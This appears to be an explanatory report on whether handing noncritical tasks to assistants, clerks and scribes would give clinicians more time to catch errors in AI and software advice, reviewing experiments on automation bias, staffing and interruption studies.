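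Students who checked more made fewer errors, though the differences were small. Those who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who did not. With incorrect alerts, students who made commission errors spent 23.6% of their time there, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that less checking caused more errors. That is plausible, but they did not assign some students to check more than others, and conscientious students may have both checked more and been better at spotting errors anyway.

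With incorrect alerts, 46% of students missed the unsafe drug despite opening the page that would have revealed the problem, compared with 35% when there were no alerts. Similarly, 45.9% followed a false alarm after opening a page that contradicted it. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing". One explanation is that people think less about what they read once they have the software's answer.

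A breast screening study found something similar earlier in the process, when people are still searching for evidence. In the experiment where readers caught far fewer cancers after the AI failed to mark them, they also looked at fewer places and for shorter periods, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

The students had no time limit and no other duties. They had been told to check, and the reference was built into the system, yet many did not open it. This is the most difficult result for the staffing proposal, because it shows that people with enough time may still not use it to check. However, the students had reasons to hurry, since they had nine scenarios to finish for two cinema vouchers and a certificate, and their mistakes would not harm a real patient. A nurse with ten spare minutes and a real patient has a better reason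 to look up a doubtful dose.

One result does support the proposal. Students spent 33.6% of their time in the reference in simple scenarios but only 19.5% in complex ones. A typical simple scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds and a typical complex one 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students spent very roughly 55 seconds in the reference in a simple scenario and 63 seconds in a complex one. But the complex scenarios had eight drugs to check instead of three, which left about 8 seconds for each drug instead of 18. Students seem to have put a fairly fixed amount of effort into checking, so each drug got less when there were more of them.

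Even so, students were about as likely to open the page for the unsafe drug in complex scenarios as in simple ones, and made no more automation bias errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call this puzzling. Perhaps the students who recognised the problem needed only a few seconds on the page, and the others would have missed it even with 18 seconds. If so, helping people understand what they read would do more good than giving them more time for each check.

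### Time pressure in pathology

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is the closest test of time pressure among practising specialists. More than half of the 28 participants had over 15 years of experience. Participants assessed the same 20 images first without AI and then with it, and 10 of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working model, and its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and often very inaccurate on the others.

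An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. Experts switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

The exact match in rates doesn't rule out an effect of the countdown. Even if every estimate were independent, numbers this small would be compatible with the countdown raising or lowering the rate by about 4 percentage points, which is a lot when the rate is 7%. Rosbach and colleagues also note that there may have been too few cases to detect an effect.

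The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 answers, which varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not test it for statistical significance.

There is firmer evidence that experts relied on the AI more when they were hurried. A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

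weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the true figure is 22%, this pathologist has also crossed the 25% line and given up a correct answer, despite moving only halfway to the AI's estimate.

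The basic formula gives a value below 0 when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore divided the size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. In the example, this is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), again 0.5.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but small difference. In the example, the pathologist's final estimate would rise from 29.6% to 30.8%. The researchers also grouped participants into four bands by years of experience. Reliance was about 0.06 lower with each step up in experience, which is about the same size as the difference between having and not having the countdown. For a hospital, who checks the software could therefore matter as much as how rushed they are.

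Greater reliance can be reasonable, as the drone experiment showed, and moving halfway toward advice makes sense if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own opinion. Without AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 points with unlimited time and 15.3 points with the countdown. With AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points, so time pressure did little harm to overall accuracy. The danger is that experts moved toward the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own.

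Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually experience time pressure from having many cases to get through, rather than from a countdown. They can hurry through easy slides to save time for a difficult one, but a 10-second limit on every image prevents this. A countdown may therefore exaggerate the effect of a busy day. But it lasts for only ten images, so it doesn't capture the effects of working for hours.

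Outside medicine, findings on time pressure conflict. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that effect in an experiment relevant to passport control, where officers may have 40 to 70 seconds for each traveller. Rosbach and colleagues cite another study in which people relied on automation less when time was short. People in a hurry may skip a machine's advice when deciding alone is quicker.

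### Recent experiments with practising clinicians

Many experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice. To measure automation bias, a study has to analyse right and wrong advice separately. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that did. Wrong advice often reduced diagnostic performance, though experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. No experiment appears to have varied clinicians' workload and measured how often they followed wrong AI advice.

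The closest study in intensive care is *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which used a realistic physical simulation and eye tracking to test whether clinicians could spot unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI. The simulation was much more like bedside work than reading a written case, but the study did not compare doctors who had few patients with doctors who had many.

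Workload should also matter in emergency care. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 35 medical providers made urgent decisions about trauma patients. AI recommendations involved a trade-off between accuracy and time. This suggests that advice takes time to consider, but the experiment does not show whether people under more pressure consider it less carefully.

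Any study of workload and automation bias would face the problem that physicians can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so counting matching errors can overstate the bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, illustrates this. When physicians could see the AI's suggestions and the AI was wrong, their first diagnosis matched its wrong one in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI was wrong but they could not see its suggestions, they made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

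In many cases that looked like deference to the AI, the physician would have made the same mistake alone. Overwork can also cause mistakes unrelated to the software. If busy doctors agreed with wrong advice more often than rested ones, researchers would have to show that the busy doctors were not simply making more of the AI's mistakes on their own. That requires four groups of doctors, busy and less busy, each with and without the AI.

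Surveys of trust cannot replace such an experiment. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, cites a study in which a higher cognitive workload reduced clinicians' trust in AI. But the 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses found that lower trust does not guarantee that people reject bad advice, so this result does not show that busy clinicians defer to software less.

Hospital records also can't easily show whether workload causes automation bias, because software changes how much work people have. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes a sepsis-prediction tool that raised clinicians' scores on a standard workload questionnaire from 43 to 57. The researchers consider a 10-point change large enough to matter. If a hospital found that its busiest staff relied most on such a tool, the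 tool might be partly why they were so busy.

### Which kinds of workload have researchers tested?

"Workload" covers several things, and a staffing change would affect each differently. The table shows findings on each from experiments with clinicians and medical students.

| Kind of workload | Who took part | Effect on automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity: more information in one decision | Medical students; general practitioners, for difficulty | No measurable effect |
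| Interruption: a second task in the middle of the first | Medical students | No measurable effect |
| Time pressure: a limit on each decision | Pathology specialists | No more frequent, slightly more reliance on the AI |
| Sustained workload: many patients and decisions over a shift | Apparently no one | Unknown |

Delegation would mainly reduce sustained workload and the number of tasks that compete for attention at once. Competing tasks had a large effect on monitoring in the flight simulator, but the prescribing and pathology experiments gave people one decision at a time. Delegation could also ease time pressure, and it could reduce interruptions if the other member of staff also answers the phone and call bells, but it does little to reduce complexity.

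Sustained workload might contribute to automation bias through decision fatigue, a proposed change in how people decide after making many decisions. In *Intensive care physicians’ experiences of decision fatigue*, Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues explored how doctors experience it on units where they make many uncertain decisions quickly. Other researchers have found that medical decisions change with time, but the causes and clinical importance of decision fatigue are still disputed. If tired clinicians tend to take the easiest option, they might accept an AI recommendation because it needs only a click. This is a reasonable guess, and an experiment could test it by showing clinicians the same wrong advice early and late in their shifts.

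Such an experiment would have to be much larger than that of Rosbach and colleagues, which had 280 decisions. Suppose clinicians give up a correct answer for a wrong one in 7% of cases, as the pathologists did, and a lighter workload would reduce this to 5%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 2,200 decisions at each level of workload to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each clinician made many of the decisions.

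## Which tasks could be handed over, and how is that meant to help?

Tasks such as fetching supplies, cleaning equipment and answering routine calls are the safest to hand over, because they need little clinical judgement and give the clinician little information about the patient. Handing them over is meant to give clinicians more time and attention for checking automated advice. But clinicians are likely to spend only part of the saved time on checking, and only some checks find an error. On one set of invented figures, a nurse who saved an hour per shift would catch one extra error about every twelve shifts.

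### What ISMP recommended

In September 2016, the American ISMP published advice for hospitals alongside its account of the Dilantin error. One recommendation was that leaders reduce distraction by trying to let people use technology without interruptions or responsibility for other tasks at the same time, though ISMP conceded that this was "easier said than done".

This advice is narrower than the staffing proposal because it covers only the time when someone is using the technology, not who should do the other tasks. A hospital could follow it by giving the pharmacy worker a quiet room for entering orders, even if the same phone calls were waiting afterward. With delegation, someone else would deal with the calls.

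In a brief on diagnosis, AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, considers it reasonable to say that high cognitive load probably affects diagnostic accuracy, but calls for more research on the causes. The brief describes an imaginary hospital that limits how many patients each doctor has according to measured workload and holds back non-urgent messages during risky periods. In this example, which is not evidence that the measures work, a doctor notices that a patient with heart failure also has pneumonia.

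The benefit of an interruption-free period depends on how long a check takes. Ballermann, Shaw and colleagues (2011), in *Validation of the Work Observation Method By Activity Timing (WOMBAT) method*, timed staff in two Canadian intensive care units and recorded 3.3 interruptions an hour for nurses. If interruptions came at random at that rate, a two-minute check would have about a 10% chance of being interrupted, and a ten-minute check about a 42% chance. Delegation could not prevent every interruption, because more than half of the nurses' interruptions led to a work conversation with a colleague, and a clerk could not always take the nurse's place in it.

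### From a saved hour to a caught error

For delegation to catch more errors by saving time, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone else takes over a task.
2. This frees time for the clinician.
3. The time does not fill up with other work.
4. The clinician spends some of it on verification.
5. Verification finds an error that the clinician would otherwise have missed.

Handing over tasks may not give nurses more time for complex care. Van Esch, Stalpers and van Mol (2026) report in *Integration of Care Assistants Into Intensive Care Nursing Teams* that 82.8% of nurses in two Dutch intensive care units that added care assistants said they gained no extra time for such care.

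The steps can be written as a formula:

extra errors caught per shift = minutes freed × share kept × share spent checking ÷ minutes per check × error rate of the advice × chance that a check finds the error

The "share kept" is the fraction of the freed time that does not fill up with other work. Suppose delegation frees 60 minutes of a nurse's shift and half of that is kept. The nurse spends a fifth of the remaining 30 minutes on checking, which is enough for three two-minute checks. If 5% of the advice is wrong and a check finds 54% of the errors, the result is:

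60 × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 2 × 0.05 × 0.54 ≈ 0.08

That is about one extra error in twelve shifts. The 54% comes from the prescribing experiment, in which 46% of students missed the unsafe drug despite opening the right page. The other inputs are invented. The table shows how the result changes with the error rate and the share of kept time that the nurse spends checking.

| Share of kept time spent checking | 1% of advice wrong | 5% of advice wrong | 20% of advice wrong |
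|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One error in about 250 shifts | One in 49 | One in 12 |
| 20% | One in 62 | One in 12 | One in 3 |
| 50% | One in 25 | One in 5 | About one per shift |

Extra checking catches the most errors where the software is least reliable. A hospital with very reliable software would gain little from extra checking, and replacing bad software might prevent more errors than giving staff time to check its output.

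In the original example, other staff would have to take over about 12 hours of work for each extra error caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the error. Stopping a dose of the wrong heart drug could easily justify 12 hours of an assistant's time, but correcting a harmless duplicate order would not. The nurse would also spend most of the freed time on other care, which is a further benefit.

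### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is that clinicians might pay better attention during checks they already make. Suppose the nurse already checks 20 pieces of advice per shift, one of which is wrong. If fewer distractions raised the chance of catching that error from 54% to 62%, the nurse would catch an extra 0.08 errors per shift, as many as with the three additional checks. ISMP's advice is aimed mainly at this effect. The flight simulations suggest the effect could be large for monitoring, but interruptions had no measurable effect on automation bias in the prescribing experiment.

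The formula also leaves out the time it takes to delegate. The *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, require a nurse to give instructions specific to the patient, including what information to collect and when to report it. The nurse must then stay available for questions and follow up with the assistant and the patient. If a task takes a nurse three minutes, and explaining it and following up take two, delegating it saves only one minute.

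The time saved by handing over tasks can also come in pieces too short to use. Ballermann and colleagues found that half of the tasks they observed, across all staff, lasted 34 seconds or less. Handing over four half-minute tasks scattered across an hour saves two minutes in total, but does not give anyone two uninterrupted minutes to look up a drug.

Some of the simplifications make the result too low. Clinicians don't choose what to check at random, and if they pick advice that looks odd, more than 5% of what they check may be wrong. Other simplifications make the result too high. A clinician may find a conflict and still believe the machine, as the nurse in the Dilantin case did, or may check good advice and wrongly reject it. Omission errors are harder to include because there is no alert to check. The clinician has to look for a problem unprompted, which is likely to take longer than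 checking a recommendation.

### What makes a task noncritical?

Four questions help to decide whether a task can be handed over:

- **Urgency:** can it wait if the other person is busy?
- **Harm:** what happens to the patient if someone does it badly?
- **Judgement:** does the person have to interpret what they find, or decide what to do next?
- **Information:** does doing the task also tell the clinician something about the patient?

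The ANA and NCSBN guidelines do not allow nurses to delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decisions, and they require the patient's condition to be stable. If it changes, the nurse has to reconsider whether the delegation is still appropriate. These rules prevent nurses in intensive care from delegating many tasks that would be routine elsewhere.

In *Effective coverage and budget implications of skill-mix change*, a simulation study of newborn care in Kenya, an expert panel estimated how much of nurses' work healthcare assistants could safely do. For admitting and discharging babies, the estimate fell from 85% in standard care to 42% in intermediate care and 22% in intensive care, where the babies are sickest.

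The information a nurse may miss by handing over a task is easy to overlook, but it is the most important consideration for automation bias. Nurses can typically delegate measuring vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, to assistants, according to *The Evolving Role of Nurses in Hospital Settings*, a scoping review. This is usually safe with a stable patient, but a nurse who takes the pulse in person may also notice that the patient is pale, confused or breathing hard.

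Suppose an assistant enters the vital signs and software uses them to calculate the patient's risk of getting worse. A nurse who doubts a low score and checks it against the charted vital signs is comparing the software with its own inputs. If the assistant made a mistake, the score and the chart will both be wrong, just as the scanner in the insulin case matched the syringe to a faulty order. To catch the mistake, the nurse would have to go and look at the patient, which is the observation that delegation removed to save a few minutes.

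When a ward is short of nurses, assistants can also end up doing tasks that require a nurse's judgement. In *Comparison of basic and specialized care between nursing assistants and professional nurses*, Espinosa Aranzales, Tibaquirá Torres and colleagues (2026) surveyed 259 assistants and 141 nurses at a university hospital in Bogotá. They sorted 57 activities by who should do them and classed 18 as critical, meaning risky to delegate, including giving medication, interpreting measurements of blood circulation and assessing a patient's neurological condition. Yet 37% of assistants reported doing neurological assessments during their shift, compared with 26% of nurses. Assistants typically spent 4 minutes on each assessment and nurses spent 10. The survey cannot show whether the shorter assessments missed anything, but it does show that tasks can move to other staff because they are available,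 even when delegating those tasks is risky.

### How much of the work could go to someone else?

"Non-nursing tasks" is a loose term for work that does not need a nurse's training. Magro, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns, Evidence, Gaps and Recommendations Across Studies of Non‐Nursing Tasks*, reviewed 28 studies and estimated that these tasks take up roughly 20–30% of nurses' time. Common examples were answering phones, ordering supplies, moving patients, delivering food trays and cleaning.

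The individual estimates ranged from 1.4% to 60%, so the average is not a reliable guide for any particular ward. In the three intensive care studies, the figures were 4%, 7% and 30.8% of nurses' time, which is between 29 minutes and about 3 hours 40 minutes of a 12-hour shift. The hour in the invented example falls within that range, but a unit that already has good support staff may not have an hour of such work to hand over.

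Experts also disagree about which tasks should be handed over. Ordering supplies is a standard example of a non-nursing task, but the Kenyan panel grouped it with administrative duties and judged that nurses should keep all of those duties.

Nurses also cannot delegate everything they do away from the bedside. For *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues (2026) observed nurses in 13 Italian medical and surgical units. Direct care took 45% of the recorded time, indirect care took 24%, and the rest went to organisational work and activities unrelated to patient care. The researchers warn that administrative or logistical tasks may still be necessary for good care. Similarly, *Prevalence and reasons for non‐nursing tasks as perceived by nurses* advises managers to start with tasks that clearly waste nursing time, because some that look wasteful still benefit the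 patient.

### Sorting the work of an intensive care unit

*Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024) lists six core tasks of intensive care clinicians. The researchers identified these tasks from hospital documents and from observations that one of them made of doctors and nurses over 30 morning shifts of eight and a half hours each. The heads of two units checked the analysis. The researchers then asked 19 data scientists and 61 clinicians how each task should be divided between people and AI.

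The study did not examine how to divide the work between groups of staff. The division in the table below is therefore a suggestion, based on applying the four questions to each core task.

| Core task | What should stay with the nurse or doctor | What could go to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | Interpreting changes and deciding how to respond | Routine measurements on stable patients, to an assistant |
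| Documenting clinical information | Recording assessments, decisions and plans | Filing, forms and registration details, to a clerk |
| Analysing medical data | Judging what results mean for this patient | Finding and organising results, to a clerk; running some tests, to a technician |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | Choosing the treatment and taking responsibility for it | Collecting the medication history and preparing some drugs, to a pharmacist or pharmacy technician |
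| Diagnostic decision-making | The whole decision | Booking tests, to a clerk |
| Interacting with patients | Assessing them and explaining their condition and treatment | Help with meals, washing and comfort, to an assistant |

Only parts of the core tasks can be handed over, mostly the preparation for a decision. The easiest tasks to hand over, such as cleaning and restocking, are not on the list of core tasks.

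Documentation looks like the best place to save time. Clinicians told Bienefeld and colleagues that it took more time than anything else. *Time Spent by Intensive Care Unit Nurses on the Electronic Health Record* analysed the computer use of 317 nurses at one institution and found that they spent at least 17% of their shifts on the electronic record. They spent an average of 12.3 hours a month documenting and only 2.6 hours reviewing patients' records. Reviewing records is one way to verify automated advice, and handing over a quarter of the documentation would free enough time to double it. Some of that time would be lost, though, when nurses had to explain what they saw before a clerk could record it.

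Delegation could also take away some of the work that nurses most want to keep. Dutch hospital planners expected care assistants to help with washing, comfort, positioning, nutrition and communication with families, but the clinicians in the Bienefeld study saw patient contact as a main reason for choosing their profession and hoped AI would give them more time for it.

It also suggests that many clinicians would spend any saved time with patients instead of checking software. Some of that time would still count as verification, because a nurse who sits with a patient may notice something the software missed.

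### One hour for an intensive care nurse

The following example uses invented figures to show how delegation might change one hour of a nurse's work. The nurse is looking after one sedated patient on a ventilator. In the second version of the hour, an assistant and a clerk can help.

| Activity | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the patient and adjusting equipment | 13 | 15 |
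| Preparing and giving drugs | 12 | 12 |
| Charting | 10 | 12 |
| Talking with colleagues and family | 8 | 11 |
| Washing and turning the patient | 7 | 4 |
| Fetching supplies and tidying | 5 | 0 |
| Routine calls and bookings | 4 | 0 |
| Checking automated advice | 1 | 3 |
| Instructing the assistant and following up | 0 | 3 |

The assistant fetches the supplies, and the clerk handles the calls and bookings. The nurse still helps to turn the patient, to examine the skin and see how breathing responds to movement. The assistant then finishes the wash. The nurse hands over 12 minutes of work but spends 3 minutes on instructions and follow-up, so she or he saves 9 minutes.

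Seven of the nine minutes go to the patient, the chart, colleagues and family. The nurse could use the other two for one extra check, such as finding out why an infusion pump's suggested dose differs from the previous hour's dose.

If every hour of a 12-hour shift went like this, the nurse would make 12 extra checks. With the same error rate and chance of success as before, those checks would catch about one extra error every three shifts. That is better than one every twelve shifts because delegation saves 108 minutes per shift instead of 60, and no other duties fill that time. In practice, the unit might ask the nurse to cover a colleague's patient during those nine minutes, or the assistant might be busy elsewhere when the supplies run out.

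The benefit also depends on timing. If the clerk takes a call while the nurse is comparing two doses, this could help more than just by saving a minute or so.

### Why a clinic is different

In a clinic, doctors usually see one patient at a time, and the pressure comes from short appointments and paperwork. In *Time utilization and perceived psychosocial work environment among staff*, a study of Swedish primary care, staff recorded their time for two weeks. They spent 37% of their working time on direct patient work and about 14% on documentation, the largest indirect task.

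Handing over paperwork helps doctors check automated advice only if the saved time is available when they need to check it. Suppose a doctor sees 16 patients in 15-minute appointments and then spends 64 minutes on letters and forms that a clerk could do. If the clerk takes them over, the doctor can finish earlier but still has only 15 minutes with each patient when the software suggests a diagnosis. The clinic could instead lengthen every appointment to 19 minutes without lengthening the doctor's day. Or it could use the hour to see four more patients, which would bring in more revenue or shorten the waiting list, but would give the doctor more advice to check and no extra time to check it.

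Some checks can wait until after the appointment. A doctor can reconsider a suggested routine referral at the end of the day, but may have to phone the patient to change a prescription.

Phone calls are also a less obvious task to delegate in clinics than in intensive care. In the Swedish study, nurses spent 43% of their direct patient time on the phone with patients or their relatives. Many of these calls could require a nurse to judge how ill someone is, so a clinic would have to separate those from booking calls before passing any to a clerk.

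Some interruptions come from the software. AHRQ notes that poorly designed decision support leads clinicians to report more interruptions and alert fatigue, in which people grow used to alerts and start to ignore them. Giving forms to a clerk doesn't remove these interruptions, because the doctor still has to deal with warnings about a patient's treatment.

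## What happens when other staff take over clinicians' tasks?

Other staff can save clinicians time, but whether patients benefit depends on who takes over the work and how the hospital uses the time saved. Patients are more likely to die in hospitals where nursing assistants make up a larger share of the nursing staff. Scribes, who do doctors' clerical work, let emergency doctors see more patients, and intensive care units seem to have fewer medication errors when a pharmacist joins the team. In the largest trial of "do not interrupt" vests for nurses, the vests did not reduce errors. The main gap in the evidence for giving tasks to other staff is that none of these studies measured how often clinicians followed wrong automated advice.

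### Adding assistants or replacing nurses

A ward's skill mix is the proportion of its staff with each qualification, such as registered nurse or nursing assistant. A hospital can give assistants a larger share of the work by adding assistants or by replacing nurses with them. Suppose a ward has 25 patients, four nurses and two assistants. Adding an assistant would give the nurses more help and leave each with about six patients. Replacing a nurse with an assistant would leave each remaining nurse with about eight. The assistants could wash the extra patients, but the nurses would have to assess them, give their drugs and respond to their alerts. If every patient generates the same amount of automated advice, each nurse would have a third more of it to check.

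In *Nursing skill mix in European hospitals*, Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2017) combined surveys of nurses with the records of 275,519 surgical patients in 188 hospitals across six countries. On average, the hospitals had six staff for every 25 patients, and four of the six were nurses. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, the researchers estimated that replacing one nurse with an assistant for every 25 patients would raise the odds of death by 21%. In an average hospital, that would mean about 15.4 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 12.8. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about 3% to 45%. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

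Aiken and colleagues' 21% figure cannot support their warning that adding assistants is also risky because it lowers the proportion of nurses. The calculation holds the total number of staff constant, so it describes replacing nurses with assistants. Adding an assistant increases the total, so an estimate of its effect would also have to include any benefit from the extra person.

Studies that compare the same ward on different days are better at separating the effects of the two kinds of staff. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, followed patients in one English hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) for three years. Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, ran a similar study in three hospitals of another trust.

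| Study | What the researchers compared | Finding for registered nurses | Finding for assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues | 138,133 hospital stays on 32 wards | Risk of death 3% higher for each day with fewer nurse hours than the ward's average | Risk of death 4% higher for each day with fewer assistant hours than average, but also higher when assistant hours were well above average |
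| Zaranko and colleagues | 19,287 days of care on 53 wards | Odds of a death on the ward that day 9.6% lower with an extra 12-hour shift | No clear link |

The 4% figure is the best support for delegation in these studies. It suggests that a ward needs enough assistants as well as enough nurses, perhaps because nurses have to do the assistants' work when there are too few assistants. *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions* gives this explanation for a similar result. In that study, patients did worse when a ward was short of either group, though a shortage of nurses usually did more harm.

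However, adding more assistants did not keep improving outcomes. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues suggest that when assistants provide more of the care, nurses may spend less time with patients and have fewer chances to notice that someone is getting worse. Alternatively, wards may bring in extra assistants when their patients are sicker. The researchers consider this unlikely because staffing was unrelated to patients' risk of death. But they assessed that risk from diagnoses and the first set of vital signs, which would not identify a patient who later became confused and needed someone to sit with them.

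Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues did not find that an hour of a nurse's time did more good on days with more assistants, though the effect may have been too weak to detect. Such an effect might be expected if assistants mainly helped by freeing nurses for skilled work. They also found that patients were more likely to die when a ward had unusually many admissions per nurse, but the number of admissions per assistant made no difference. Nurses have to assess new patients themselves, so assistants can do little to reduce this work.

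A quasi-experimental study, which compares groups without assigning them at random, may be the closest test of adding assistants without removing nurses. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues report that it found mixed effects on deaths and worse results on several other measures. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that adding assistants is safe, although the evidence against replacing nurses is much stronger.

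A newer American study of replacing nurses covered 2,676 hospitals and nearly 6.6 million patients insured by Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, according to Danford's news item *Study* (2024). The researchers projected 10,947 more deaths a year if every hospital reduced its proportion of registered nurses by 10%, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The projection assumes that the lower proportion of nurses would cause the deaths. Replacing nurses may not save money either. According to *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, most research links a lower proportion of nurses to unchanged or higher net costs.

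These studies provide little evidence about automation bias, because patients die for many reasons unrelated to software, and most errors in following software do not kill anyone. A related study by Smith and colleagues, which Zaranko and colleagues describe, is somewhat more informative. Hospitals failed to respond to the decline of their sickest patients more often when they had fewer nurses, but the number of assistants made no difference. Some of those failures could have been omission errors, but others could have happened because a nurse knew about the problem and had no time to deal with it.

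### Scribes for doctors

A medical scribe accompanies a doctor and does clerical tasks such as writing notes, finding old records, booking tests and printing discharge papers. Human scribes are a good test of delegation because most of these tasks are noncritical and the doctor remains responsible for the notes. Software can now write notes too, but it raises separate questions.

In *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors' productivity and patient throughput*, Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned scribes to the shifts of 88 doctors in five Australian emergency departments. Doctors saw an average of 1.31 patients an hour with a scribe and 1.13 without one, a gain of about 16%. Patients' median stay in the department fell from 192 minutes to 173. Scribes helped most when they worked with senior doctors who assessed patients on arrival, and made no clear difference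 in areas for less urgent cases.

The researchers did not measure how long doctors spent on documentation or whether they stayed after their shifts to finish it. But the patient numbers show that much of the saved time went to seeing more patients. A doctor who sees 1.13 patients an hour has about 53 minutes of working time for each, and one who sees 1.31 has about 46. A scribe would have to save more than seven minutes per patient before the doctor had any extra time to think about each case.

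Scribes do not always lead doctors to see more patients. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* describes a randomised pilot in US veterans' hospitals. Clinics with scribes had about 8 more visits per full-time post in cardiology, and 12 more in orthopaedics, than clinics without them. But the number of patients each clinician saw in a day did not change, so it is unclear whether the clinicians' days became any fuller.

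In two other studies, doctors reported spending at least some of the time saved on patients they already had. *Scribe Impacts on Provider Experience, Operations, and Teaching* compared a group of emergency doctors before and after scribes arrived. The doctors had much less charting during and after their shifts, and said they used the time for patient care and, to a lesser extent, teaching. *Medical Scribes in an Orthopedic Sports Medicine Clinic Improve Productivity* cites a randomised trial in which foot and ankle surgeons worked with scribes remotely. The surgeons reported spending 14 minutes with each patient, compared with 11.4 minutes without a scribe. The extra 2.6 minutes would be enough for a short check of a drug reference, but the surgeons may have spent it talking to the patient or examining them.

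It is unclear whether scribes make care safer. In the Australian trial, doctors and scribes reported 16 safety incidents, or about one in every 300 consultations. In half of them, the scribe helped to prevent an error. For example, a doctor ordered a scan while the wrong patient's record was open, and the scribe noticed and corrected the mistake. But nobody reported incidents from shifts without scribes, so this rate has no comparison. Voluntary reports also miss most incidents, and people may be more willing to report an error they prevented than one they made.

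The trial design that Walker and colleagues used could also test whether scribes help doctors catch software's mistakes, which their trial did not study. Researchers could assign scribes to shifts at random, have specialists review the software's advice afterward, and count how often doctors had followed it when it was wrong. Detecting a fall in that rate from 7% to 5% would take about 2,200 decisions with scribes and another 2,200 without. The trial included 5,098 patients on scribed shifts alone, so a study of that size could be large enough if the software gave advice on at least half of the patients and each doctor's decisions were not too alike.

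### Vests that ask people not to interrupt

Some hospitals try to protect nurses' attention during medication rounds, often by giving them vests marked "do not interrupt". Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, tested the vests on four wards of an Australian hospital and used four others for comparison. Staff on the vest wards also received training, reminders and strategies for diverting interruptions, and patients received an explanation.

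Before the trial, nurses were interrupted 57 times per 100 doses, and about 88% of these interruptions had nothing to do with the medication. The programme prevented about 15 unrelated interruptions per 100 doses. But nurses found the vests hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% wanted the programme to become hospital policy. Westbrook and colleagues did not measure errors.

Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) tested whether "do not interrupt" vests reduce medication errors in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*. They randomly assigned 30 units in four French hospitals to use the vests or carry on as usual, then excluded one unit because of missing data. Trained observers watched nurses prepare and give drugs. The table shows the share of doses with at least one error or interruption.

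| Units | Errors before | Errors during the trial | Interruptions before | Interruptions during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vests | 4.9% | 7.1% | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Without vests | 6.4% | 6.2% | 23.8% | 20.8% |

Errors rose in the units with vests, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 45% fall in errors, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. Nurses wore the vests for 90% of the doses, so low use does not explain the result. Of the 29 nurses who answered a survey, 55% thought the vest was not useful, and 28% thought it increased interruptions.

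The Australian programme may have worked better because it gave people a way to divert interruptions. The French researchers did not tell nurses how to respond to interruptions, and a vest does not remove the need for someone to answer a relative's question or a ringing phone. Delegation might prevent these interruptions if another member of staff answers instead.

Even successfully protecting nurses from interruptions might not prevent many errors. In the French trial, nurses made errors with 6.9% of the doses for which they were interrupted and 6.5% of the others, according to Berdot and colleagues' counts for both groups. In *Interruptions in medication administration*, an editorial about the Australian trial, Rafferty and Franklin note that earlier studies had linked interruptions to medication errors, but that researchers had yet to prove that interruptions directly cause them.

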